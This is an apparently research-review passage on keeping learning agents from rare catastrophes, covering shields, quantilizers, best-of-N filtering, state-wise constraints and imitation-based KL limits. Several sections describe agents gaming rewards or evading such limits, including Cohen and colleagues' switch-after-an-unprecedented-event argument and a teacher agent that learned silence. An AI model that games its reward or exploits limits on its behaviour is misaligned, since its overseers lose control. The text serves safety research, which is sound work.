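Listing every state quickly becomes impossible. Ten gauges with 100 possible readings each give 10²⁰ combinations. Jansen and colleagues' full model of one Pac-Man maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. They reduced it to about 10¹² by leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. They then handled each ghost separately and calculated only what could happen within ten steps. The calculation for the largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core. The results with three and four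 ghosts suggest that looking only ten steps ahead leaves out information that matters for safety.

The safe set can also be too small to be useful, or even empty if a random fault can rupture the tank from any state. The designers then have to use a shield that permits some risk.

In the reported experiments, shields usually reduced performance only slightly, and some improved it. Alshiekh and colleagues tested theirs in grid worlds, a driving simulation, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. In the driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. ProSh got less reward than CPO in the point robot's goal task and slightly less in the car's. In Kwon and colleagues' results above, adding the training term and the shield lowered the return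 by between 6% and 18% in five tasks and changed it little in absolute terms in the other three.

The shields produced gains in the earlier experiments because crashes and captures were frequent, carried penalties and often ended the episode, so blocking them left the agent more time to learn and collect reward. Preventing a rupture that happens once in a million episodes brings no such gain. At the five-state plant, the shield would reduce output by one unit for every step in state 2 on which the controller would otherwise have run hot, and almost no shift would have had a rupture to prevent.

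## Limits that hold for every state or action

A cap on the maximum ratio limits how much likelier any outcome can become, including failures that nobody has listed and that a shield would therefore miss. If the plant's trusted policy ruptures a tank in one episode in a million, and no outcome may become more than ten times as likely, then the new policy ruptures a tank in at most one episode in 100,000.

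### Choosing from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that stays within such a cap. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests that the trusted distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.

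Suppose the plant's operators run the column hot on 5% of shifts, warm on 25% and cool on 70%, and hotter running makes more product. With q at 0.1, the best tenth of shifts consists of all the hot shifts and a fifth of the warm ones. The quantilizer therefore runs the column hot half the time and warm the other half, which is ten times as often as the operators run it hot and twice as often as they run it warm.

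Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The best fraction has a total probability of q under D, so scaling it up to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q. An action on the boundary gets less, and the rest get nothing. For every action, and for any cost c that is never negative,

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

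The quantilizer never uses the cost c, so the bound also holds for costs that nobody specified. If the trusted policy's mean loss is 0.1 units, the quantilizer's is at most 1 unit. The adversary in the dual form of CVaR is subject to the same cap. A KL limit of the same size, ln 10 (about 2.3 nats), would allow a rupture in about one episode in five.

Taylor also proved that no other policy gets more proxy reward than the quantilizer for the same limit on worst-case mean cost. Carey (2019) restates the theorem in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its mean under the trusted distribution D is at most k. For any policy S, let t be the largest ratio S(a)/D(a). An adversary can set the cost to k/D(a) for the action with that ratio and to zero for all others. The trusted policy's mean cost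 is then k, and the mean cost of S is tk. The worst case therefore depends only on the maximum ratio. Among policies with a ratio of at most 1/q, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward because it raises the best actions to the cap before it gives any probability to worse ones.

If S takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, the possible harm has no limit. Carey points out that this affects algorithms that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. When actions are continuous, such as valve positions, the trusted distribution gives each exact position a probability of zero, so always choosing one position makes the ratio infinite.

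The theorem assumes that proxy reward can overstate how good an action is by any amount but can understate it only by a limited amount. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large too, operators might cause great harm on some shifts and equally great benefits on others. A quantilizer could repeat the harmful actions and leave out the beneficial ones. Carey proves that in that case only exact imitation has a guarantee. This is less of a problem for catastrophes, because a cost of 1 for a rupture and 0 otherwise is never negative, so the cap on the probability of a rupture holds whatever the hidden benefits are.

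The cap restricts rare good actions as much as rare bad ones. Suppose operators use an excellent technique on one shift in 10,000. If q is 0.1, the agent can use it on at most one shift in 1,000. To allow it on every shift, designers would have to raise the factor from 10 to 10,000, which would also allow a rupture in 1% of episodes.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions in the trusted distribution tend to have very high or very low value. But a good distribution can rule out some indirect dangers. An agent that aims only to do well enough might build a second agent that maximises reward without restraint, because that is an effective way to achieve its aim. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if the trusted distribution makes building such an agent very unlikely.

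### Six decisions in a row

The quantilizer's main weakness is that its factor multiplies over separate decisions. With q at 0.1, two decisions allow a hundredfold rise and six allow a millionfold rise.

Suppose a rupture takes six risky choices in a row, and the trusted controller makes each with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others, so it ruptures the tank in one episode in a million. If each risky choice also makes the most product at that step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes all six every time. The tank then ruptures in every episode, although no single choice is more than ten times as likely as under the trusted controller.

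Compounding raises the risk of a rupture less when one wrong choice is enough to cause it. Suppose the trusted controller opens the wrong valve with probability one in a billion at each of 1,000 steps, whatever the state. The quantilizer then does so with probability at most one in 100 million per step, so its risk per episode is at most one in 100,000. Compounding matters for disasters that need several unusual choices together, or an unusual choice in a state that other unusual choices lead to.

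Designers can avoid the compounding by quantilizing over whole plans. The agent considers complete plans for an episode, ranks them by total proxy reward and picks from the best tenth. The episode then counts as one decision, so the factor is 10 however many steps the episode has. When a plant responds partly by chance, a plan has to be a rule for reacting to events, which makes it a policy.

The price is a smaller improvement. Suppose an episode has 1,000 independent decisions, and the trusted policy has an even chance at each of making one extra unit of product or none:

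| Method | Mean extra units | Largest factor over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 500 | 1 |
| Best tenth of whole plans | 528 | 10 |
| Best 99.77% of actions at each step | 501 | 10 |
| Better half of actions at each step | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Good and bad luck mostly cancel over 1,000 decisions, so even the best tenth of plans is only slightly better than average. Splitting the same factor of ten across the individual decisions gives an even smaller improvement. If the agent instead captures most of the possible gain at each decision, there is no longer any useful guarantee about the whole episode.

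*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions differently, by assuming that costs are independent. It shows that an algorithm can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, so computation is not a major obstacle. But the assumption seems to exclude harms such as a rupture that depends on a combination of six choices.

### An early test with human demonstrations

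In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using whole episodes that people had played. Carey ranked the episodes by a flawed proxy reward, kept the highest-scoring fraction and trained a neural network to imitate those episodes. In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far right the car was, while the true aim was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, the proxy was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, while the true aim was to stay up and move forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, but trapping the ball between two bumpers counted as cheating.

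Agents that maximised the proxy scored well on it in all three tasks but badly on the true aim. In Mountain Car, for instance, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every task. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better in Hopper with q at 0.01, though larger values of q brought little improvement, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

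In theory, Video Pinball is the most favourable of the three tasks because it is the only one where hidden reward is never positive. A shortage of data may explain some of the disappointing results in that game. Carey had 380 pinball episodes, so the best 1% is about four episodes, compared with 38 in Hopper. The networks also only approximate a quantilizer, and can give some probability to an action that no demonstrator took. None of the tasks contains a rare catastrophe, so the results concern ordinary flaws in a reward.

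### Choosing the best of N samples

People who use language models often apply a ratio cap without calling it one. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response y can win only if the model wrote it at least once, so

$$\Pr(y\ \text{wins})\ \le\ 1-(1-D(y))^N\ \le\ N\,D(y).$$

The same bound holds for a whole set of responses, such as all the harmful ones. If the model writes a harmful response one time in a million, the best of 256 responses is harmful at most about one time in 3,900. Because the method compares complete responses, the factor of 256 applies once to the whole response instead of compounding with each word.

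In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a version with a safety filter. A safety model rejects responses it rates as unsafe, and the reward model then chooses among the rest. The bound still applies if giving no answer counts as safe, because the filter only removes candidates. They show that the bound can be nearly exact.

Let ε be the probability that one sample is unsafe but passes the filter. If such a response always gets the top score, the method returns one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where N is the number of samples. This probability reaches 63% at about 1/ε samples and 95% at three times as many. In the paper's example, the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model shrink in proportion to √ε. When ε is one in a million, the filter's root-mean-square error is at most 0.001, so it would look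 excellent in an ordinary accuracy test.

In less extreme cases, the outcome depends on which kind of response gets the highest scores. For a score t, let A be the probability that one sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B be the same probability for unsafe samples. The chance of returning an unsafe response is at least

$$(1-A)^N-(1-A-B)^N.$$

This is the probability that no safe sample scores above t and at least one unsafe sample does. If very high scores are mostly errors on unsafe responses, A becomes negligible compared with B at high thresholds, and drawing more samples makes an unsafe choice almost certain. In a toy simulation, 1% of samples were unsafe but passed the filter, and their reward scores had five times as much random error as those of safe samples. The share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

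The effect on real language models was smaller and depended on the reward model. The researchers used 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, drew up to 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used a separate classifier to judge whether each response was harmful. With one sample, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were harmful. With 256 samples, the rate rose to 13.4% under the Beaver reward model but fell to 6.8% under Skywork. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference came from the ranking. Harmful responses outscored every safe candidate in 11.7% of cases under Beaver and in 5.3% under Skywork.

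These rates are far too high for the cap to matter, since 256 times 9.1% is well over 100%. A ratio cap only constrains harms rarer than one in N, and the experiments don't show how close selection comes to the cap for those. The 9.1% also shows how much depends on the starting model, since no limit on change can make a model safer than the one it starts from.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto propose keeping the distribution of the final choice close, in chi-squared divergence, to the distribution of responses that pass the filter. The resulting bound on unsafe choices doesn't grow with the number of samples. But with Skywork and 256 samples, their method chose harmful responses in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N.

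Their theory covers independent samples that the system filters and ranks once. They suspect agents that repeatedly steer towards high scores may amplify errors more, but they don't measure this. The ratio cap would allow much more amplification, since choosing the best of 256 samples at each of three decisions permits a factor of nearly 17 million.

### The largest cost in an episode

A limit can also apply to the harm at the worst step of an episode instead of the total harm. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of limit for harms such as collisions, which a single bad step can cause. Constraining every step separately would be too slow, because the computing time grows almost with the cube of the episode's length.

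Their method, SCPO, adds a number M to the state that records the largest cost so far. At each step the agent incurs only the amount by which the new cost exceeds that record:

$$D_t=\max(C_t-M_t,\,0),\qquad \sum_t D_t=\max_t C_t.$$

If the costs at four steps are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the increments in the largest cost so far are 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to 7. The largest cost is therefore an ordinary sum, so the theory behind CPO still applies with some changes. The sum has no discounting, so late harm counts in full. A tank rupture counts once, even if the tank stays ruptured for the rest of the episode.

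SCPO then requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_t C_t\big]\le w.$$

SCPO takes the largest loss at any step of each episode, but its limit applies to the average of these maximums over episodes. At the plant, each bad episode has a single loss, so the expected maximum equals the mean loss, which is 0.1 under both policies. The limit therefore can't distinguish the policy that ruptures tanks from the one that spills product. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in expectation and that violations can still occur in use. They strongly recommend adding an explicit safety monitor for safety-critical applications.

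They also prove a bound on the expected maximum after each update, with a slack of 2(H + 1)ε√(δ/2), where H is the number of steps, δ the step size and ε the largest change in expected cost in any state. With their settings of 1,000 steps and a step size of 0.02, the slack is about 200ε. This is smaller than CPO's slack at a discount factor of 0.99, but a single rare state can still make ε large enough that the bound is useless.

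The researchers tested SCPO on 14 combinations of robots and obstacles. The robots had to reach a goal, and the researchers set the safety limit to zero for every method that had one. The table gives results for a simple point robot, averaged over two training runs. TRPO has no safety limit, and TRPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty on cost.

| Method | Return, 8 hazards | Cost, 8 hazards | Return, 1 pillar | Cost, 1 pillar |
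|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.58 | 0.541 | 2.61 | 0.290 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.59 | 0.512 | 2.58 | 0.122 |
| CPO | 2.64 | 0.294 | 2.55 | 0.234 |
| SCPO | 2.58 | 0.143 | 2.59 | 0.004 |

SCPO reduced the cost a great deal with almost no loss of return. The pillar result is the easiest to interpret because each step in contact with the pillar adds 1 to the cost, so a mean of 0.004 is one such step in 250 episodes. That is good for a robot learning to steer, but it is still far above a rate of one in a million.

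With a limit of zero, these methods all have the same goal of preventing any cost. The comparison therefore suggests that the largest cost is easier to learn from in these tasks, but it doesn't show that limiting the largest cost gives a stronger guarantee.

In a task with a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step, but the robot took longer routes around the hazards, so its total cost per episode was higher than under several other methods. If the harm is permanent, such detours could raise the risk per episode.

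Learning from the largest cost also produces unbalanced training data. Every increment after the worst step of an episode is zero, so the network that predicts future increments trains mostly on zeros. Zhao and colleagues discard many of these zeros, which helped in their tests.

### Adding the variance

Some of the same researchers later tried to control how the largest cost varies between episodes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, observe that SCPO can still allow violations at a significant rate if they have a long tail. Their method, ASCPO, limits the mean E of the largest cost plus k times its variance V:

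$$E+kV\le w.$$

By Cantelli's inequality, which Canary also uses, the largest cost then stays within w with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1},$$

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have.

This limit separates the plant's policies. The variance is about 10,000 for the policy that ruptures tanks and about 1 for the leaky one. With k at 1, their scores are about 10,000 and 1.1. The variance also reflects differences between starting states, and is about 10 for the policy that loses 100 units on the rare shifts that begin with a blocked vent.

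High confidence requires a large k, which raises the score. Suppose no policy has a smaller variance than the leaky one. To guarantee its limit with a failure probability of one in a million, k would have to be about 1,000. The leaky policy's score would then be about 1,000 units, a hundred times the largest loss it ever causes. The formula also guarantees nothing if some policy never causes a loss, because ψ is then zero. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid that problem, since the confidence would be 1 − 1/(k² + 1) for every policy.

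The proof requires several maxima over all states, which Zhao and colleagues found too unstable to use in training. They replaced some with averages and treated others as settings to tune by hand. The practical version of TRPO similarly limits the mean divergence instead of the maximum. Neither practical version keeps the guarantee for rare states.

ASCPO still performed well on average cost. The researchers report that, across 19 tests with seven robots, it generally brought cost close to zero faster than the alternatives, including SCPO, and learned the task quickly. However, in a drone task with eight hazards, PCPO had a lower cost per step, though it learned slowly and unsteadily. In three tasks with walking robots, the Lagrangian method also had a low cost per step, partly because its robots learned the task slowly and so had longer episodes.

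### A separate cap for each state

An expected-cost limit adds up the time an agent spends in every state, so less time in one bad state can make room for more in another. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give every state its own limits:

$$\rho_{\min}(s)\ \le\ \sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)\ \le\ \rho_{\max}(s)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The middle term is the state's density, which is the occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ. Capping the density of one state is the same as limiting expected cost, where the cost is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Qin and colleagues point out that covering every state this way would require a separate cost function for each state, and infinitely many if the state space is continuous.

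The caps therefore hold for every state, but each still limits an average over episodes. A nonzero cap also allows more ruptures if they happen later, as a discounted cost budget does.

Designers could also apply the quantilizer's idea to density caps by capping every state at ten times its density under the trusted policy. This would cover harmful states that nobody has listed, and the factor of ten would not multiply from one decision to the next. But it would keep the agent out of every state that the trusted policy never reaches, including useful ones. Discounting would also weaken the cap. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the trusted policy's ruptures all happen at the first step, the cap would allow a rupture at step 1,000 in nearly a quarter of episodes.

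The algorithm enforces the caps with a separate Lagrange multiplier, or penalty weight, for each state. It estimates density from sampled episodes, grouping nearby states together when states are continuous. A state that never appears in the sample, and has no near neighbours there, gets an estimated density of zero, so its multiplier stays at zero.

The method suits shared resources better than rare disasters. In one simulation, electric vehicles drove through part of Manhattan with 1,024 road junctions and 137 charging stations, and each station had a limit on crowding. Qin and colleagues' method kept within the limits, while CPO and two other methods that constrain expected cost exceeded some of them. It also earned the highest reward, so the separate limits didn't visibly reduce performance. The researchers say their algorithm doesn't guarantee that the limits hold during training and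 that it sometimes broke them in the first iterations. That may be acceptable for a crowded charging station in a simulation, but a real plant could lose its tank before training finished.

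## Catastrophes that nobody listed in advance

Shields and limits on cost, CVaR or failure probability all require designers to specify what counts as harm. Limits on divergence or on the maximum ratio require a trusted policy instead. The choice therefore depends partly on which of these the designers can supply.

A list of catastrophes is easier to write if it names outcomes instead of causes. "The tank ruptures" covers a stuck valve, a faulty gauge and every other cause, including those no engineer has thought of. A limit on the probability of rupture applies to all of them, but a shield also needs a model of how ruptures happen.

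A shield can fail to prevent kinds of harm that nobody listed. The shield at the five-state plant prevents ruptures by making the controller vent gas. If the gas harmed people downwind and nobody had listed that harm, the shield would make it more common.

### Learning to predict danger

Designers who can recognise a failure but can't say what leads to it can train a neural network to predict it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did this with a signal that is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Their network, called the safety critic, estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training raises the estimate for actions that the current policy favours but the data don't contain, so that the critic's errors tend to overstate the risk. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's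 estimate. If the estimate is too high, it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that zero failures is impossible because the agent must fail a few times to learn. Their bound on the failure probability after each update has the same slack term as CPO's.

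Recent work lets the agent avoid some of those failures. *SAFER* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, stages them in a simulator. Partly trained drivers and scripted disturbances cause the accidents, and an expert records what the driver should have done in every state along the way. A network then learns from the recorded collisions to predict how likely a planned sequence of actions is to end in one. This is a clear improvement if crashes are expensive, but people still have to decide which kinds of accident to stage.

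Other methods predict danger with a world model, a network that learns how the environment responds to actions. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses one to predict constraint violations when a robot handles objects. But the model can be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An agent that searches hard for reward will therefore tend to find actions that the model misjudges.

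*When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a method for correcting for this while the system runs. The method compares the model's predictions with new observations, estimates the current error and adjusts the safety estimate. This should help when the controlled system starts to behave differently from the model, but it doesn't help with a harm that nobody has recognised, because the method uses a classifier trained on known safe and unsafe runs to define failure.

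### What an imitation cannot rule out

A trusted policy would make a list of catastrophes unnecessary, but designers seldom have one whose exact probabilities they can look up. Instead, they train a network to imitate trusted people from records of what those people did. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit measured from such an imitation can fail to control a capable agent, even if the people would never cause harm.

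Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart. Suppose the plant's operators never open the drain valve under pressure, but the imitation does so one time in a million. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has a divergence of zero from it and an infinite divergence from the operators. Ordinary training of the imitation doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the divergence in the other order, of the operators from the imitation, which leaves out actions the operators never take.

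The paper's main theorem suggests that more data hardly helps solve this problem, even for an ideal learner. This learner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the operators' behaviour. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations count for more. The learner updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it sees more behaviour, and it predicts by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

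Now take any one of these programs and add an instruction: if event E ever happens, stop behaving like an operator and pursue as much reward as possible. Suppose the addition takes Δ bits. As long as E has never happened, the original program and the altered one have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the original. The altered program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Since this is true of every program, the imitation gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^−Δ of its probability once E happens. An agent that switches to that behaviour therefore diverges from the imitation by a limited amount:

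$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \Delta\ \text{bits},\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

Here ξ is the imitation, h is the history so far, and π is a policy whose expected reward exceeds v, which can be any target below the maximum. K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, in this case the reward function U, the event E and the product of v and the probability that ξ gave to the history. The constant d covers the code for searching through policies. (The published theorem is looser by a factor of about two, but its proof gives this bound.)

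The bound covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long that is, because the switch draws on the agent's fixed budget only once. The agent can also wait before switching, since imitating the operators uses none of that budget. It can imitate them until something unprecedented happens and use the budget then.

The largest safe budget grows extremely slowly with the amount of training data, because there will always be unprecedented events with short descriptions. One example is "the billionth step", for an agent that hasn't yet taken that many. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

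How worrying this is depends on Δ. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitation would give the behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and a budget of 14 nats would let the agent switch to it for certain. A program that searches for the best policy probably needs far more than 20 bits. At 1,000 bits, switching would take 693 nats, well beyond a lifetime budget of 10 or 20. But an agent allowed to diverge by 0.001 nats per step, with no limit on the total, would have a budget of 693 nats after 693,000 steps. The theorem is therefore most troubling for long-lived agents whose budget grows as they act.

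The theorem shows that an agent can get almost all of the achievable reward with limited divergence. The conclusion that this is dangerous depends on a further premise, that near-maximal reward would require something disastrous, such as taking control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues assume this premise, citing earlier work. But the same counting argument applies to any behaviour with a short description. An instruction such as "open the drain valve" requires no search for the best policy, so following it should take much less divergence.

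Other measures of distance aren't necessarily safer. The paper proves that under a limit on total variation distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the proxy reward. This is true even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy. In that case, a KL limit would at least rule out actions that the trusted policy never takes.

### The silent teachers

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. It was also the imitation from which the researchers measured the agent's divergence. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

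The usual penalty on divergence was hard to tune, so the researchers built the limit into the agent's network. The agent was allowed a total of 10 or 20 nats of divergence in each conversation and could choose when to use it.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies before the conversation ends. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted in still more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee empty replies, but it moved towards the same pattern.

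GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halves the average divergence per token. Silence became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. They conclude that people who fine-tune language models should track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

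The experiment supports part of the theory, namely that an agent can use up its budget early to enter a simple pattern, which the imitation will then continue. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, since silence is simple for other reasons.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent did something people never do. The researchers note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." That seems right for real teachers. But Mixtral learned from written text, which may well include blank forms and broken transcripts with nothing after each speaker's name, and nobody measured how common those are. The budgets were also large, since 20 nats is enough to make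 a one-in-485-million event certain. There were only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because its agent earned too little reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to change the imitation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely each action is. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. For each action it takes the lowest probability that any model in the set gives:

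$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\nu(a\mid h).$$

Suppose there are two plausible models of a plant operator. One assigns a 60% probability to venting and 40% to holding steady. The other assigns 50% to venting, 45% to holding steady and 5% to opening the drain valve. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it vents 50% of the time, holds steady 40% of the time and never opens the drain valve on its own. The remaining 10% of the time, it asks the operator what to do.

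A model belongs to the set 𝓜_α if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as likely. If α is less than δ times the correct model's initial weight, the correct model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. While the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the operator would. A KL limit measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit measured from the operator, and anything the operator would never do keeps a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

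The imitator also asks questions less and less often. The 2021 paper proves that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an unlimited run. This bound would allow, for example, a probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The proof doesn't require resets, so it covers a plant with only one tank.

In a toy example, an imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent it replaced. A client left for good once it was clear that the recommendations didn't match their taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, or roughly one for every 25 requests, and no client ever left.

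Real policies would need far more models, and the number of questions could grow with them. Paul Christiano raised this objection when michaelcohen (2021) announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Harmful models might behave correctly almost all the time and each go wrong at a different moment, so each question would eliminate only one of them. If the correct model takes 100 more bits to describe than a harmful one, it could take about 2¹⁰⁰ questions to eliminate the harmful models.

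Cohen replied that the correct model should be the simpler one, because a harmful model has to compute both the correct behaviour and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler to describe than the whole. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs far fewer questions if the demonstrator never acts at random and the total weight of the harmful models is small enough compared with the weight of the correct one. Christiano accepted this for that case, but thought there was a significant chance that the harmful weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times the correct weight or more, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure that ratio.

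The more immediate obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the imitator for a large model. Its definition requires searching through every plausible program, which is far beyond any computer. A natural approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action. But networks trained on the same records may give similar probabilities in a situation those records don't cover. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse the approximation where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour would limit what a more capable agent could achieve.

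Pessimism about rewards is already practical. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating responses. Policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one, and they moved far from the original model. A pessimistic reward model helps against ordinary flaws in a reward, but it can't replace a pessimistic imitator, because a harm that the reward model doesn't detect won't lower the score.

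### How long an agent has to keep asking

Plaut and colleagues study asking for help without Solomonoff induction or Bayes' rule. At each step their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if there has been none so far. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these chances, and the agent's regret is how far its own product falls short of the mentor's:

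$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent's action}).$$

Doing well later can't improve the product, because one step with a chance of zero makes the whole product zero. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as runs get longer.

The agent never observes the chances μ_t and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it behaves the same way whatever the catastrophe is. Any guarantee therefore covers every kind of catastrophe, listed or not. The only requirement, which the paper calls local generalization, is that an action borrowed from the mentor's answer to a similar situation must be nearly as safe as the mentor's action for the current one. The borrowed action can be less safe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

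Even so, the paper proves that, in general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, then, the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe and the agent would almost certainly cause one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The agent can't learn about one section from answers about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The agent asks no questions about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrong at about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

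The agent can ask its mentor less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too varied. One standard measure of variety is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Another is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, as is a finite VC dimension if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated on a few unusual cases.

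The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. At each step it draws a policy according to these weights and takes the action that policy proposes, unless the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action, in which case it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes infrequent, and the distance check ensures that each mistake is nearly as safe as the right action.

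An agent with a job to do must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add rewards and environments in which some moves can't be undone. In their example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying can't tell beforehand which is which.

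Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck with low reward forever counts as a success. The 2025 paper compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. It proves that the average shortfall in reward per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The key step is showing that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general must also end up in states nearly as good as the mentor's.

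The algorithm may need to ask a very large number of questions. If n numbers describe a situation and a run lasts T steps, the bound on questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. When n = 10, the bound on extra catastrophes shrinks as T to the power −1/22, so reducing that factor to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. These are worst-case bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them a great deal. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

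It also relies on a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. The paper compares this to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which is still an open problem. The approach can also be no safer than the mentor. At a plant, the mentor would have to answer before each doubtful action, for as long as the doubt lasted.

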